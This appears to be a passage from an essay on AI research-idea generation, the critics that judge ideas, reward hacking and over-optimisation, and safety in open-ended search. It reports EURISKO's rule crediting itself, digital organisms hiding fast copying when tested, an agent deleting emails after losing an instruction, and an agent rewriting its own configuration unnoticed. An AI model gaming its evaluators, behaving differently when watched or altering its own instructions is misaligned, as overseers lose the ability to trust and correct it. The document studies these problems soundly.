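The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier one was above 0.8, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas were not duplicates, even though the researchers had listed the titles of earlier ideas in the prompt and instructed the model not to repeat them. This check compares the agent's ideas only with one another, so all 200 could already have been published.

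### Old ideas in new words

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research documents written by language models. The experts found that 24% either paraphrased earlier work, with methods that matched it point by point, or borrowed heavily from it, in both cases without credit. These documents also got past built-in plagiarism detectors. In separate controlled experiments, automatic detectors also did poorly at catching ideas that a language model had copied on purpose.

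The experts' instructions mattered. Reviewers usually judge how new an idea seems, and an idea can seem new because they haven't read the paper it comes from. Gupta and Pruthi's experts instead looked for an earlier paper that the idea might have come from. In the 2024 study, 80 of the 298 reviews did link to earlier papers to explain why a proposal wasn't new, but reviewers spent only about half an hour on each proposal and had four other scores to give. Some of the agent's lead in novelty may therefore have come from ideas whose sources the reviewers didn't recognise.

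### Training a critic on results

Even if experts can't tell from a proposal whether an idea will work, a model might learn to do so from the results of earlier experiments. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave a model two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, and asked it to predict which would do better on most of a set of benchmarks. Both ideas came from the same published paper, so somebody had already tested them under comparable conditions.

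They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, let it search for related papers from before June 2024, and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave it both when the ideas were shown in one order and when they were swapped. Training raised accuracy from about 51% to 77%.

Training the model to explain its reasoning before it answered didn't help. It left accuracy at 48%, and training the model only on which idea had won worked better. Wen and colleagues suspect that the explanations were poor, because they came from a version of the model that couldn't yet do the task.

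On 45 pairs about language models, the trained system was right 64.4% of the time. Panels of five specialists, deciding by majority vote, were right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. The gap between the system and the panels is only seven pairs.

A model could do well on published pairs by learning a shortcut, such as picking the newer idea, since authors tend to report that their own method wins. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer. They also tested 289 other possible shortcuts, such as favouring more specialised ideas. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when a shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser, so shortcuts may explain some, but not most, of its success.

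The hardest test used unpublished ideas from the sequel by Si and colleagues. The system predicted whether each idea would beat the method it was meant to improve on, and was right in 21 of 33 cases. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models for the same kind of task, using results from public leaderboards.

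In all this work, the benchmarks define usefulness before the critic receives either idea. The critic can predict which method will score higher, but it can't judge whether the benchmark measures anything worth improving.

### Do citations measure usefulness?

Citations record what researchers valued, without requiring a benchmark. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair cited significantly more than the other. They trained a critic called Scientific Judge to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Training raised the accuracy of a model with 30 billion parameters from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model. The trained model was about as accurate on papers from 2025, which were newer than any in its training data.

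They then used a smaller version of the critic to train a generator, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up. The critic compares each idea in a batch with every other, and the idea's share of wins is its reward. Nobody carried out the ideas, but three other language models, voting by majority, preferred the trained generator's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. When an untrained critic replaced Scientific Judge, the figure was 73.0%, so the citation data helped, but most of the improvement didn't depend on them.

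Busy topics and well-known authors also attract citations, so it is hard to tell whether such a critic learns usefulness or popularity. Tong and colleagues reduced the influence of fame by testing on pairs linked to the same author and matched by date and subfield. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points on these pairs and on pairs with closely matched topics.

The critic also got better at predicting two things it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy at picking the ICLR paper with the higher review scores rose from 76.8% to 88.5%, and its accuracy at picking the paper that had attracted more attention online rose from 78.1% to 86.3%. Reviewers usually score a paper before it has many citations, so the first result suggests the critic learned something about quality as experts see it. The second suggests it also learned what attracts attention. A fashionable topic could raise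 all three measures, so these tests can't separate usefulness from popularity.

A better test would compare the critic's choices with experimental outcomes, because popular ideas can fail in experiments, but Tong and colleagues didn't run one. Their critic also reads abstracts, which usually report how the research turned out, and it wouldn't have that information in a day-dreaming loop. As they acknowledge, some important papers receive few citations at first, so a critic trained on citations may learn to reject those papers. For now, the evidence supports using the critic to forecast attention, some of which goes to useful work.

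Taste can also be personal. *TIGER* (2026) describes a system that learns one researcher's preferences from a fixed set of judgements and uses those preferences as a reward for generating ideas. The system adds separate quality checks to guard against reward hacking.

### Making novelty a condition

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested what happens when ideas have to pass a novelty judge before anyone tries them. They built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce undesirable behaviour in small language models, such as *sycophancy*, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. An agent proposes a training method, applies it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and receives a score. Each of several benchmarks measures the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result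 that the method closes. The score is the geometric mean of these shares.

Without guidance, the agents mostly chose the same approach for each problem. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

For these two problems, Chen and colleagues repeated the search with a filter. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, searched the web and rated from 1 to 100 how surprising a method would be to a researcher who knew the literature. Only methods that scored above 60 could go on to training, but an agent could submit any number of new proposals. This reverses minimal criteria novelty search, because novelty becomes the minimum standard and performance determines which of the accepted methods is best.

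The filter raised the winning method's novelty rating from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Human researchers' ideas scored 36 and 41. On the benchmarks, the filtered search did better than the ordinary one for sycophancy and equally well for power seeking.

In a separate audit, another model held conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour. The new method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the new method for sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one and barely improved on the untrained model. The filter therefore pushed the search towards different methods without making it reliably better or worse.

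Two problems are too few for a general conclusion. Judge models also rated novelty, and an agent that can keep submitting proposals will sometimes pass because a rating was too high. Some of the rise in novelty may therefore reflect the judges' errors.

### Is judgement the bottleneck?

Language models can easily produce thousands of ideas, so the difficult part may now be choosing the good ones. The 2024 study offers some evidence for this. Two of the study's sets of proposals came from the same generator and differed only in who had chosen them. Reviewers gave the set picked by a researcher an overall score of 5.34, and the set picked by a judge model 4.85. However, reviewers' opinions of proposals turned out to be weak predictors of results.

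Generating ideas can also be the bottleneck if most of them are the same, because a critic can't select a good idea that was never generated. Suppose that 1 distinct idea in 1,000 is good. A batch of 4,000 distinct ideas would contain at least one good idea 98% of the time, but a batch of 200, like the one Si and colleagues' agent produced, would do so only 18% of the time.

Suppose a batch of 200 ideas does contain one good idea. A critic that picks the better of two ideas 64% of the time, like the trained system on the 45 pairs, would on average rank about 72 of the others above the good one. At 77%, that number would fall to about 46. A real critic might do better, because many bad ideas are easier to reject than the ideas in published papers.

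These mistakes matter more when tests are slow or expensive, and judgement is the bottleneck mainly in those cases. Testing every idea on the list down to the 73rd would take about 7,500 hours, or nearly four working years, at the pace of the researchers in the sequel. At 30 minutes per idea, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, it would take a day and a half of computing.

Where tests were quick, the agents did well without expert judgement about what to try. On all seven problems for which experienced researchers had proposed methods, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the best of about 150 attempts scores well partly by luck. But the agents did no better in a further 30 runs that started from a human idea than in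 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

People had still chosen the problems and the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents have no test to improve against when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built one. For experiments that last days, they propose training models to forecast results, as Wen and colleagues did, so the agents can decide what to try first.

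## Reward hacking when the objective is not fixed

A search that tries about 150 methods and keeps the one with the highest score, as Chen and colleagues' agents did, selects for good methods. It also selects for methods that the score overrates. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of how this can go wrong. They compare a true reward, which captures what somebody wants, with the proxy that the search tries to raise. If $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward of a policy $\pi$, the pair is *hackable* when there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

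$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like an improvement but makes things worse.

### When a proxy is safe to raise

One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which have a higher true value together. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If one set of rooms then has a higher proxy score than another, its true value is at least as high.

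That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. If it cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, it earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. If it always cleans the kitchen, it earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. More generally, the main theorem shows that when a program can choose among all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. Considering only policies close to the best on the proxy doesn't help. For a finite list of policies, some safe and useful proxy always exists, but nobody can check that a given proxy is safe without knowing the true reward.

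Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. Under it, a dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, although a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under that definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some existing policy is hackable only if maximising the proxy yields less true reward than that policy.

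Skalse and colleagues' definition refers only to the order of the policies, so it also applies to critics that compare things without scoring them, but their theorem doesn't, because its proof relies on rewards that add up. Pareto dominance is an exception to the theorem. Suppose a critic ranks one cleaning policy above another only if no room can expect less cleaning and at least one can expect more. Every improvement by this standard is a true improvement, whatever positive values the rooms have and however randomly the robot acts. So a critic that leaves some pairs unranked can be both useful and unhackable, which the theorem rules out for a single reward unless it ranks policies exactly as the true one does. However, this critic can't choose between cleaning the attic and cleaning the other two rooms. The protection also depends on measuring every room correctly. For ideas, it would require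 that judgements of novelty and usefulness be accurate and that nothing else matter.

### The over-optimisation curve

The definition leaves open how much optimisation is too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this carefully for language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels. They then optimised a chatbot against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the chatbot's answers improved.

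They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised chatbot and the original one. When the chatbot wrote $n$ answers and the proxy picked the best, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The gold score rises at first, at a rate set by $\alpha$, and $\beta$ determines how soon it turns down. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, the gold score would peak at about 150 answers and fall back to its starting level at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with $\ln d$ in place of the second $d$.

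Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so they tolerated more optimisation. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise more. A penalty for moving away from the original chatbot worked like stopping early and did not improve the trade-off. However, the gold model is a stand-in for people, so the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they want.

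### The best of a hundred ideas

Part of the problem comes from selection alone. Suppose a loop generates 100 ideas whose true quality varies like a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A judge sees each idea's quality plus an independent error of the same size. Gao and colleagues give the formula for what to expect from an idea with score $s$, where $X$ is true quality and $Z$ is the error:

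$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)} = \frac{s}{2}$$

The highest of the 100 scores is about 3.5 on average. Half of that is quality and half is error, so the top-scoring idea has an expected quality of about 1.8 and is overrated by the same amount. The best idea in the batch has an expected quality of about 2.5, but it usually doesn't get the highest score.

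If the same judge ranks the ideas instead of scoring them, the same idea comes first, with the same quality. It would also win a tournament judged on the same impressions, or be the only idea to pass a gate that accepts one. The harm comes from selecting on the judge's errors, and changing the format of the verdict doesn't remove them. Scores do have a small advantage over rankings, which contain no number to correct. Anyone who knows how reliable the judge is can halve the 3.5 to get a realistic estimate of the idea's quality.

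Over-optimisation also occurs with direct alignment methods, which adjust a chatbot to people's comparisons of answers without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for true quality. Correcting for the length of answers didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. These methods still treat the chatbot's own probabilities as an implicit reward, so the results don't fully test what happens without a numerical reward.

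Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found a limit that doesn't depend on turning comparisons into scores at all. If a system learns from $M$ comparisons and may diverge from its starting policy by at most $K$, the improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\ K\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues' upper bound holds for any way of using the comparisons. When the number of comparisons is the limit, doubling the improvement gained from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. They liken the process to using noisy comparisons to pick from a series of normally distributed draws, much like the example of the judge and the 100 ideas.

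Random error alone can't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall. In the example with 100 ideas, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so selecting harder never lowers expected quality. They think the main reason for the fall is that optimisation produces answers unlike any the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers may have been better in the training data, so the proxy keeps favouring length after it has stopped helping. This is a bigger problem than random error in a search for novelty, which deliberately looks for ideas unlike those its critic has seen.

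### What a better verdict can change

Some non-numerical critics do have an advantage, but it comes from giving more information or making fewer errors. If the judge has to write down its reasons for preferring an idea, somebody can check them. For example, if it prefers the tree-ring method because the method dates the salt to a single winter, anyone who knows that sodium moves between rings can see the mistake, which a score of 3.5 would have hidden. A written description of the fault can also help in judging new ideas, such as other methods that rely on sodium staying in place. Aouad and colleagues' model leaves out this benefit because it treats the quality of each answer as independent of the rest.

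However, someone still has to check the critic's written reasons, and a wrong but persuasive reason may make an error harder to notice. A generator can also learn to produce ideas for which the critic writes favorable reasons. If the loop can keep only one idea, it also has to rank the written verdicts, and the theory of the Natural Language Actor-Critic simply assumes that this is possible.

Using several critics can help, whatever form their verdicts take. The table shows the same calculation for a panel that averages its members' scores, where each member makes errors as large as the single judge's.

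| Panel | Expected quality of the favourite | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Four judges with independent errors | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Four judges whose errors correlate at 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Any number of judges whose errors correlate at 0.3 | at most 2.2 | at least 0.7 |

With a correlation of 0.3 between its judges, a panel remains slightly worse than four independent judges, however large it gets. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation, so panels help in practice. But training a generator against the whole panel will push it towards ideas that all the judges overrate.

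A moving standard offers another kind of protection. If novelty counts and the archive grows, a trick that fools the critic once is no longer new, so the generator can't collect the same undeserved credit forever. The weakness is that it can look for another trick, or for a variation that the archive doesn't recognise. Updating the standard with fresh human judgements is more promising. Gao and colleagues calculate that, if people retrain the reward model in $k$ equal rounds over a total distance $d$, the final true score should rise by

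$$\beta\, d \ln k$$

Each doubling of the number of rounds would therefore add the same amount. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round. Extra rounds don't reduce the part of the problem that comes from random error. An archive that grows only with the generator's own finds has no correction from outside, so it can change the standard without making it more accurate.

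### Rules and organisms that passed their tests

Programs exploited their critics long before language models existed. EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program that could revise its own rules, gave each rule a numerical worth, which it raised when the rule contributed to a valuable discovery. One new rule quickly reached nearly the maximum worth. Lenat found that it watched for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules could change nearly all of the program's code, including any safeguard he might add, so he eventually put a small part of the code where the rules couldn't modify it.

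EURISKO had no fixed target and chose what to explore as it went along, but this did not protect it from reward hacking. The rule tampered with its score indirectly, by changing a list of discoverers' names from which the program computed the score. A critic that used the same list to praise the discoverers in words would have made the same mistake.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues chose 32 stories for *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* from 90 that researchers in evolutionary computation had sent them. In many of them, a program satisfied its fitness function without doing what the researchers intended, or exploited a bug that nobody knew about. Skalse and colleagues mention a similar case from 2002, in which an evolving electronic circuit that was supposed to generate an oscillating signal instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

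Those programs had targets, but one of the stories, from Charles Ofria, has no target and a critic that only accepts or rejects. Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. He wanted to study evolution without mutations that speed up copying, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying still got faster, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying there. After he made the two environments look alike, the organisms evolved to use their faster methods at random, only some of the time, so some still passed. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed in the main environment over whole family lines.

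An accept-or-reject critic with no goal beyond a single restriction was therefore just as open to gaming as a score. Ofria solved this by observing the behaviour he cared about where it happened, which is easier for copying speed than for the worth of an idea. Recent judge models have similar weaknesses. In the rubric experiments, scores from weak judges kept rising while outside tests suggested that the answers were getting worse.

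### Generators that aim at the verdict

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that people shouldn't build agents whose goal is to get high evaluations for their plans. In the design he criticized, an actor proposes plans and a *grader* evaluates them. Suppose people want diamonds, and the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. The actor's goal is to get high estimates rather than to produce diamonds. Among the enormous number of possible plans, some would make the grader overestimate wildly, and a capable enough actor will look for them.

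Turner compares a child who wants to work hard at school with one who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard. At first they behave alike. As they get cleverer, the second child learns what sways his mother's judgement and does more of it, while the first has no reason to look for her blind spots.

This argument challenges Gwern's hope that judging is easier than making. According to Turner, that advantage disappears when the generator knows how the judge works and designs its proposals to exploit the judge. His subjective estimate was about a 95% chance that people would fail to train a grader secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% even if the grader was somewhat more intelligent.

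Turner's argument concerns what a finished agent tries to do, so it doesn't condemn the use of a grader during training. It also doesn't condemn using evaluations to choose among options. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most enjoyable is using an evaluation to find a good afternoon. Turner warns against looking for an afternoon that would produce the highest possible evaluation.

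Critics of the argument reply that an agent's goals have to come from somewhere. If a trainer mistakenly rewards an agent for pictures of diamonds, it may come to want pictures, and it will then pursue them as hard as it would have pursued diamonds. Turner answers that such an agent doesn't search for flaws in its own values, so those values don't have to withstand that kind of search. His critics respond that an agent that wants cheap diamonds could keep asking how many impurities a diamond may contain, which would also take it to the limit of what it counts as a diamond.

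They also object that a grader only has to be good enough for the actor whose plans it grades, and that it can reject a plan it can't assess. Another objection is that searching for highly rated plans is useful, and that people who give it up may lose to competitors who don't. A grader can also leave questions open. If nobody has decided whether diamonds or sapphires are better, the grader can give higher ratings to plans that help people find out, whereas an agent with fixed values needs the answer in advance.

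Turner is right that deliberately searching for flaws is worse than stumbling on them, but the replies are also right that his alternative still needs a reliable way to instil the intended values. In a day-dreaming loop, whether flaws are sought or stumbled on depends on the generator. In Gwern's basic design, the generator proposes links between concepts and needs no information about the critic, so the problem is mainly one of selection, as with the judge with 100 ideas. Turner's danger would arise if the generator began optimizing for approval, perhaps after training on the critic's verdicts. Replacing scores with written verdicts wouldn't prevent this, because the generator could optimize for praise instead.

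### Searching less hard

Another response is to use the imperfect critic without searching for the idea it ranks highest. *Satisficing* means accepting the first idea that meets a set standard. A *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, chooses at random from the top fraction $q$ of some base distribution, such as the ideas a generator normally produces. If $q$ is close to 0, it behaves like an ordinary optimiser, and if $q$ is 1, it just samples from the base distribution.

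Whatever critic it uses, a quantiliser can make no outcome more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. With a $q$ of 0.1, a disastrous idea that comes up one time in a thousand in the base distribution will come up at most one time in a hundred.

Two cases show what these methods give up. In the first, the judge of the 100 ideas makes only ordinary errors. In the second, each idea has a 1% chance of being a trick that always gets the highest score but has a true quality of −10.

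| How the loop chooses | Average quality, ordinary errors only | Chance of choosing a trick | Average quality, with tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 1.8 | 63% | −5.7 |
| Random choice among the top 10 | 1.2 | 10% | 0.1 |
| First idea with a score above 2 | 1.3 | 11% | 0.0 |
| Random choice among all 100 | 0 | 1% | −0.1 |

Caution does nothing but lower quality when the errors are ordinary, but it avoids most of the damage from tricks. Even then, the result is hardly better than choosing at random. The example is deliberately harsh, and more of the benefit would remain with milder tricks.

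The satisficer has no general guarantee, because a generator that has learned the trick can produce it first. A quantiliser is safe only if its base distribution is. If a tenth of the generator's normal output were tricks, a quantiliser with a $q$ of 0.1 could choose a trick every time without violating its guarantee. The guarantee also limits good surprises as strictly as bad ones. If an idea comes up once in a million attempts, the quantiliser would choose it at most once in 100,000 selections, which is a serious drawback when the search is meant to find rare ideas.

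*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes setting $q$ according to how reliable the proxy is, so that an agent optimises less in unfamiliar territory. This is sensible when someone can estimate the proxy's errors on new cases. But that estimate is least trustworthy for new ideas, which are what the search is meant to find, and a cautious choice of $q$ would keep the generator close to what it already does.

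### Whether to build open-ended systems

Giving up optimisation has costs, and so does giving up open-ended search. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argue that any superhuman intelligence would have to keep making discoveries, and that training on a fixed collection of data won't produce this ability. They call a system *open-ended* if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error when predicting product number $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The two conditions are

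$$\text{novel: for all } t < T \text{ there is a } T' > T \text{ with } \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{learnable: } \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] \text{ whenever } t < t' < T$$

Some later product is always harder to predict, but seeing more of the products always helps an observer predict them. These conditions exclude random static, the source of the noisy TV problem, because an observer soon has nothing left to learn from it. Whether a system meets them also depends on the observer. For example, a mouse could find a series of aircraft designs novel without learning anything from them.

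Their example of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level, shows that a system can be open-ended and still have a fixed objective. AlphaGo's strategies kept surprising expert players, who could learn from them, but its objective was always to win.

If people can no longer understand a system's products, they can't guide it, and by Hughes and colleagues' definition it is no longer open-ended for them. The definition still allows harmful products, since the design of a new poison could be both novel and learnable. Hughes and colleagues therefore want researchers to work on safety and open-endedness together, because the right safeguards may depend on how a system works.

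In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) describe the underlying tension as one between creativity and control. They compare two societies that want to develop a technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, which helps discovery but could also spread methods for making weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists may study and share, which is safer but may prevent the discovery. They don't claim to know the right balance. They note that small changes to the starting conditions of an open-ended search may have unpredictable effects, but the search may also have regularities that people could learn to use.

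In *Position* (2026, first posted in 2025), Sheth, Wehner and colleagues argue that safety has to come before the deployment of open-ended agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a fixed reward, so people can predict that a program will tend towards behaviour that earns a high reward. A system that keeps seeking novelty gives them no fixed reward on which to base a prediction. Approval can also become outdated, because a system whose products are safe today may later produce something dangerous that no test of today's products would reveal.

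This is a good argument against certifying such a system only once. It gives less support to the claim that open-ended systems are a special case, since any program that keeps changing can become dangerous after a test. The incidents Sheth and colleagues describe involve ordinary agents with long-running tasks. One started deleting a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first. They present these incidents as early signs of the problem, not examples of fully open-ended AI.

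The practical disagreement is over timing. Sheth and colleagues want the risks dealt with before large-scale deployment, and in one passage before any further development. Hughes and colleagues would develop the systems and their safeguards together. Both views allow deployment to be delayed, because researchers can study an open-ended system in a simulation. Delaying development would conflict with Hughes and colleagues' approach and leave safety researchers without the systems whose behaviour they need to understand.

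### What is left to specify

A system that chooses its own goals still has an objective in the rule it uses to choose them, and that rule can be misspecified. In OMNI-EPIC, one critic judges whether new tasks are interesting, and a separate test checks whether the robot has learned each one. Both can be wrong. If the task generator were rewarded for every new task the robot passed, it could write tests that the robot passes by standing still.

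Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three things that can differ in open-ended search. The *ideal objective* is what the designers hope for, the *explicit incentives* are what the search selects for, and the *agent incentives* are the goals the resulting agents end up pursuing. The explicit incentives are usually a guess about what will lead to something good, such as "be different from what came before". People can't check that guess against the ideal objective, because they don't yet know what the search will find. Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking is difficult to apply for the same reason, since it requires a true reward for every possible result.

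Designers can still specify what they would never accept, using a minimal criterion or a strict priority. For example, they can forbid the release of a pathogen without foreseeing what the system will discover. But they can only forbid dangers they know how to describe. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will be hackable with respect to people's broader values, which is a reason to add limits even when the task sounds harmless.

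They can also specify who may change the standard. Users of Picbreeder came to want pictures they couldn't have imagined, which nobody would call reward hacking. A system that changed people's taste by flattering them would be different. The standard changes in both cases, so you can't tell from the change alone whether something has gone wrong. A reasonable test is whether people would still accept the new standard if they knew how the system had led them to it, though a persuasive enough system might pass that test too.

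Human evolution is an uncomfortable precedent for open-ended systems. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who use birth control and care about art and justice. Ecoffet and colleagues regard much of what is good about humanity as a result of this break with evolution's incentives, but judged by reproduction alone, it looks like reward hacking. The designers of an open-ended system would be in evolution's position, and they couldn't assume that the system's new goals would be good for them.

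Lenat's repair to EURISKO suggests a compromise. Designers could let the standard of interest change while preventing the system from changing the limits or the procedure by which people revise that standard. People would also have to notice when a change had gone wrong. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent that set up a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.
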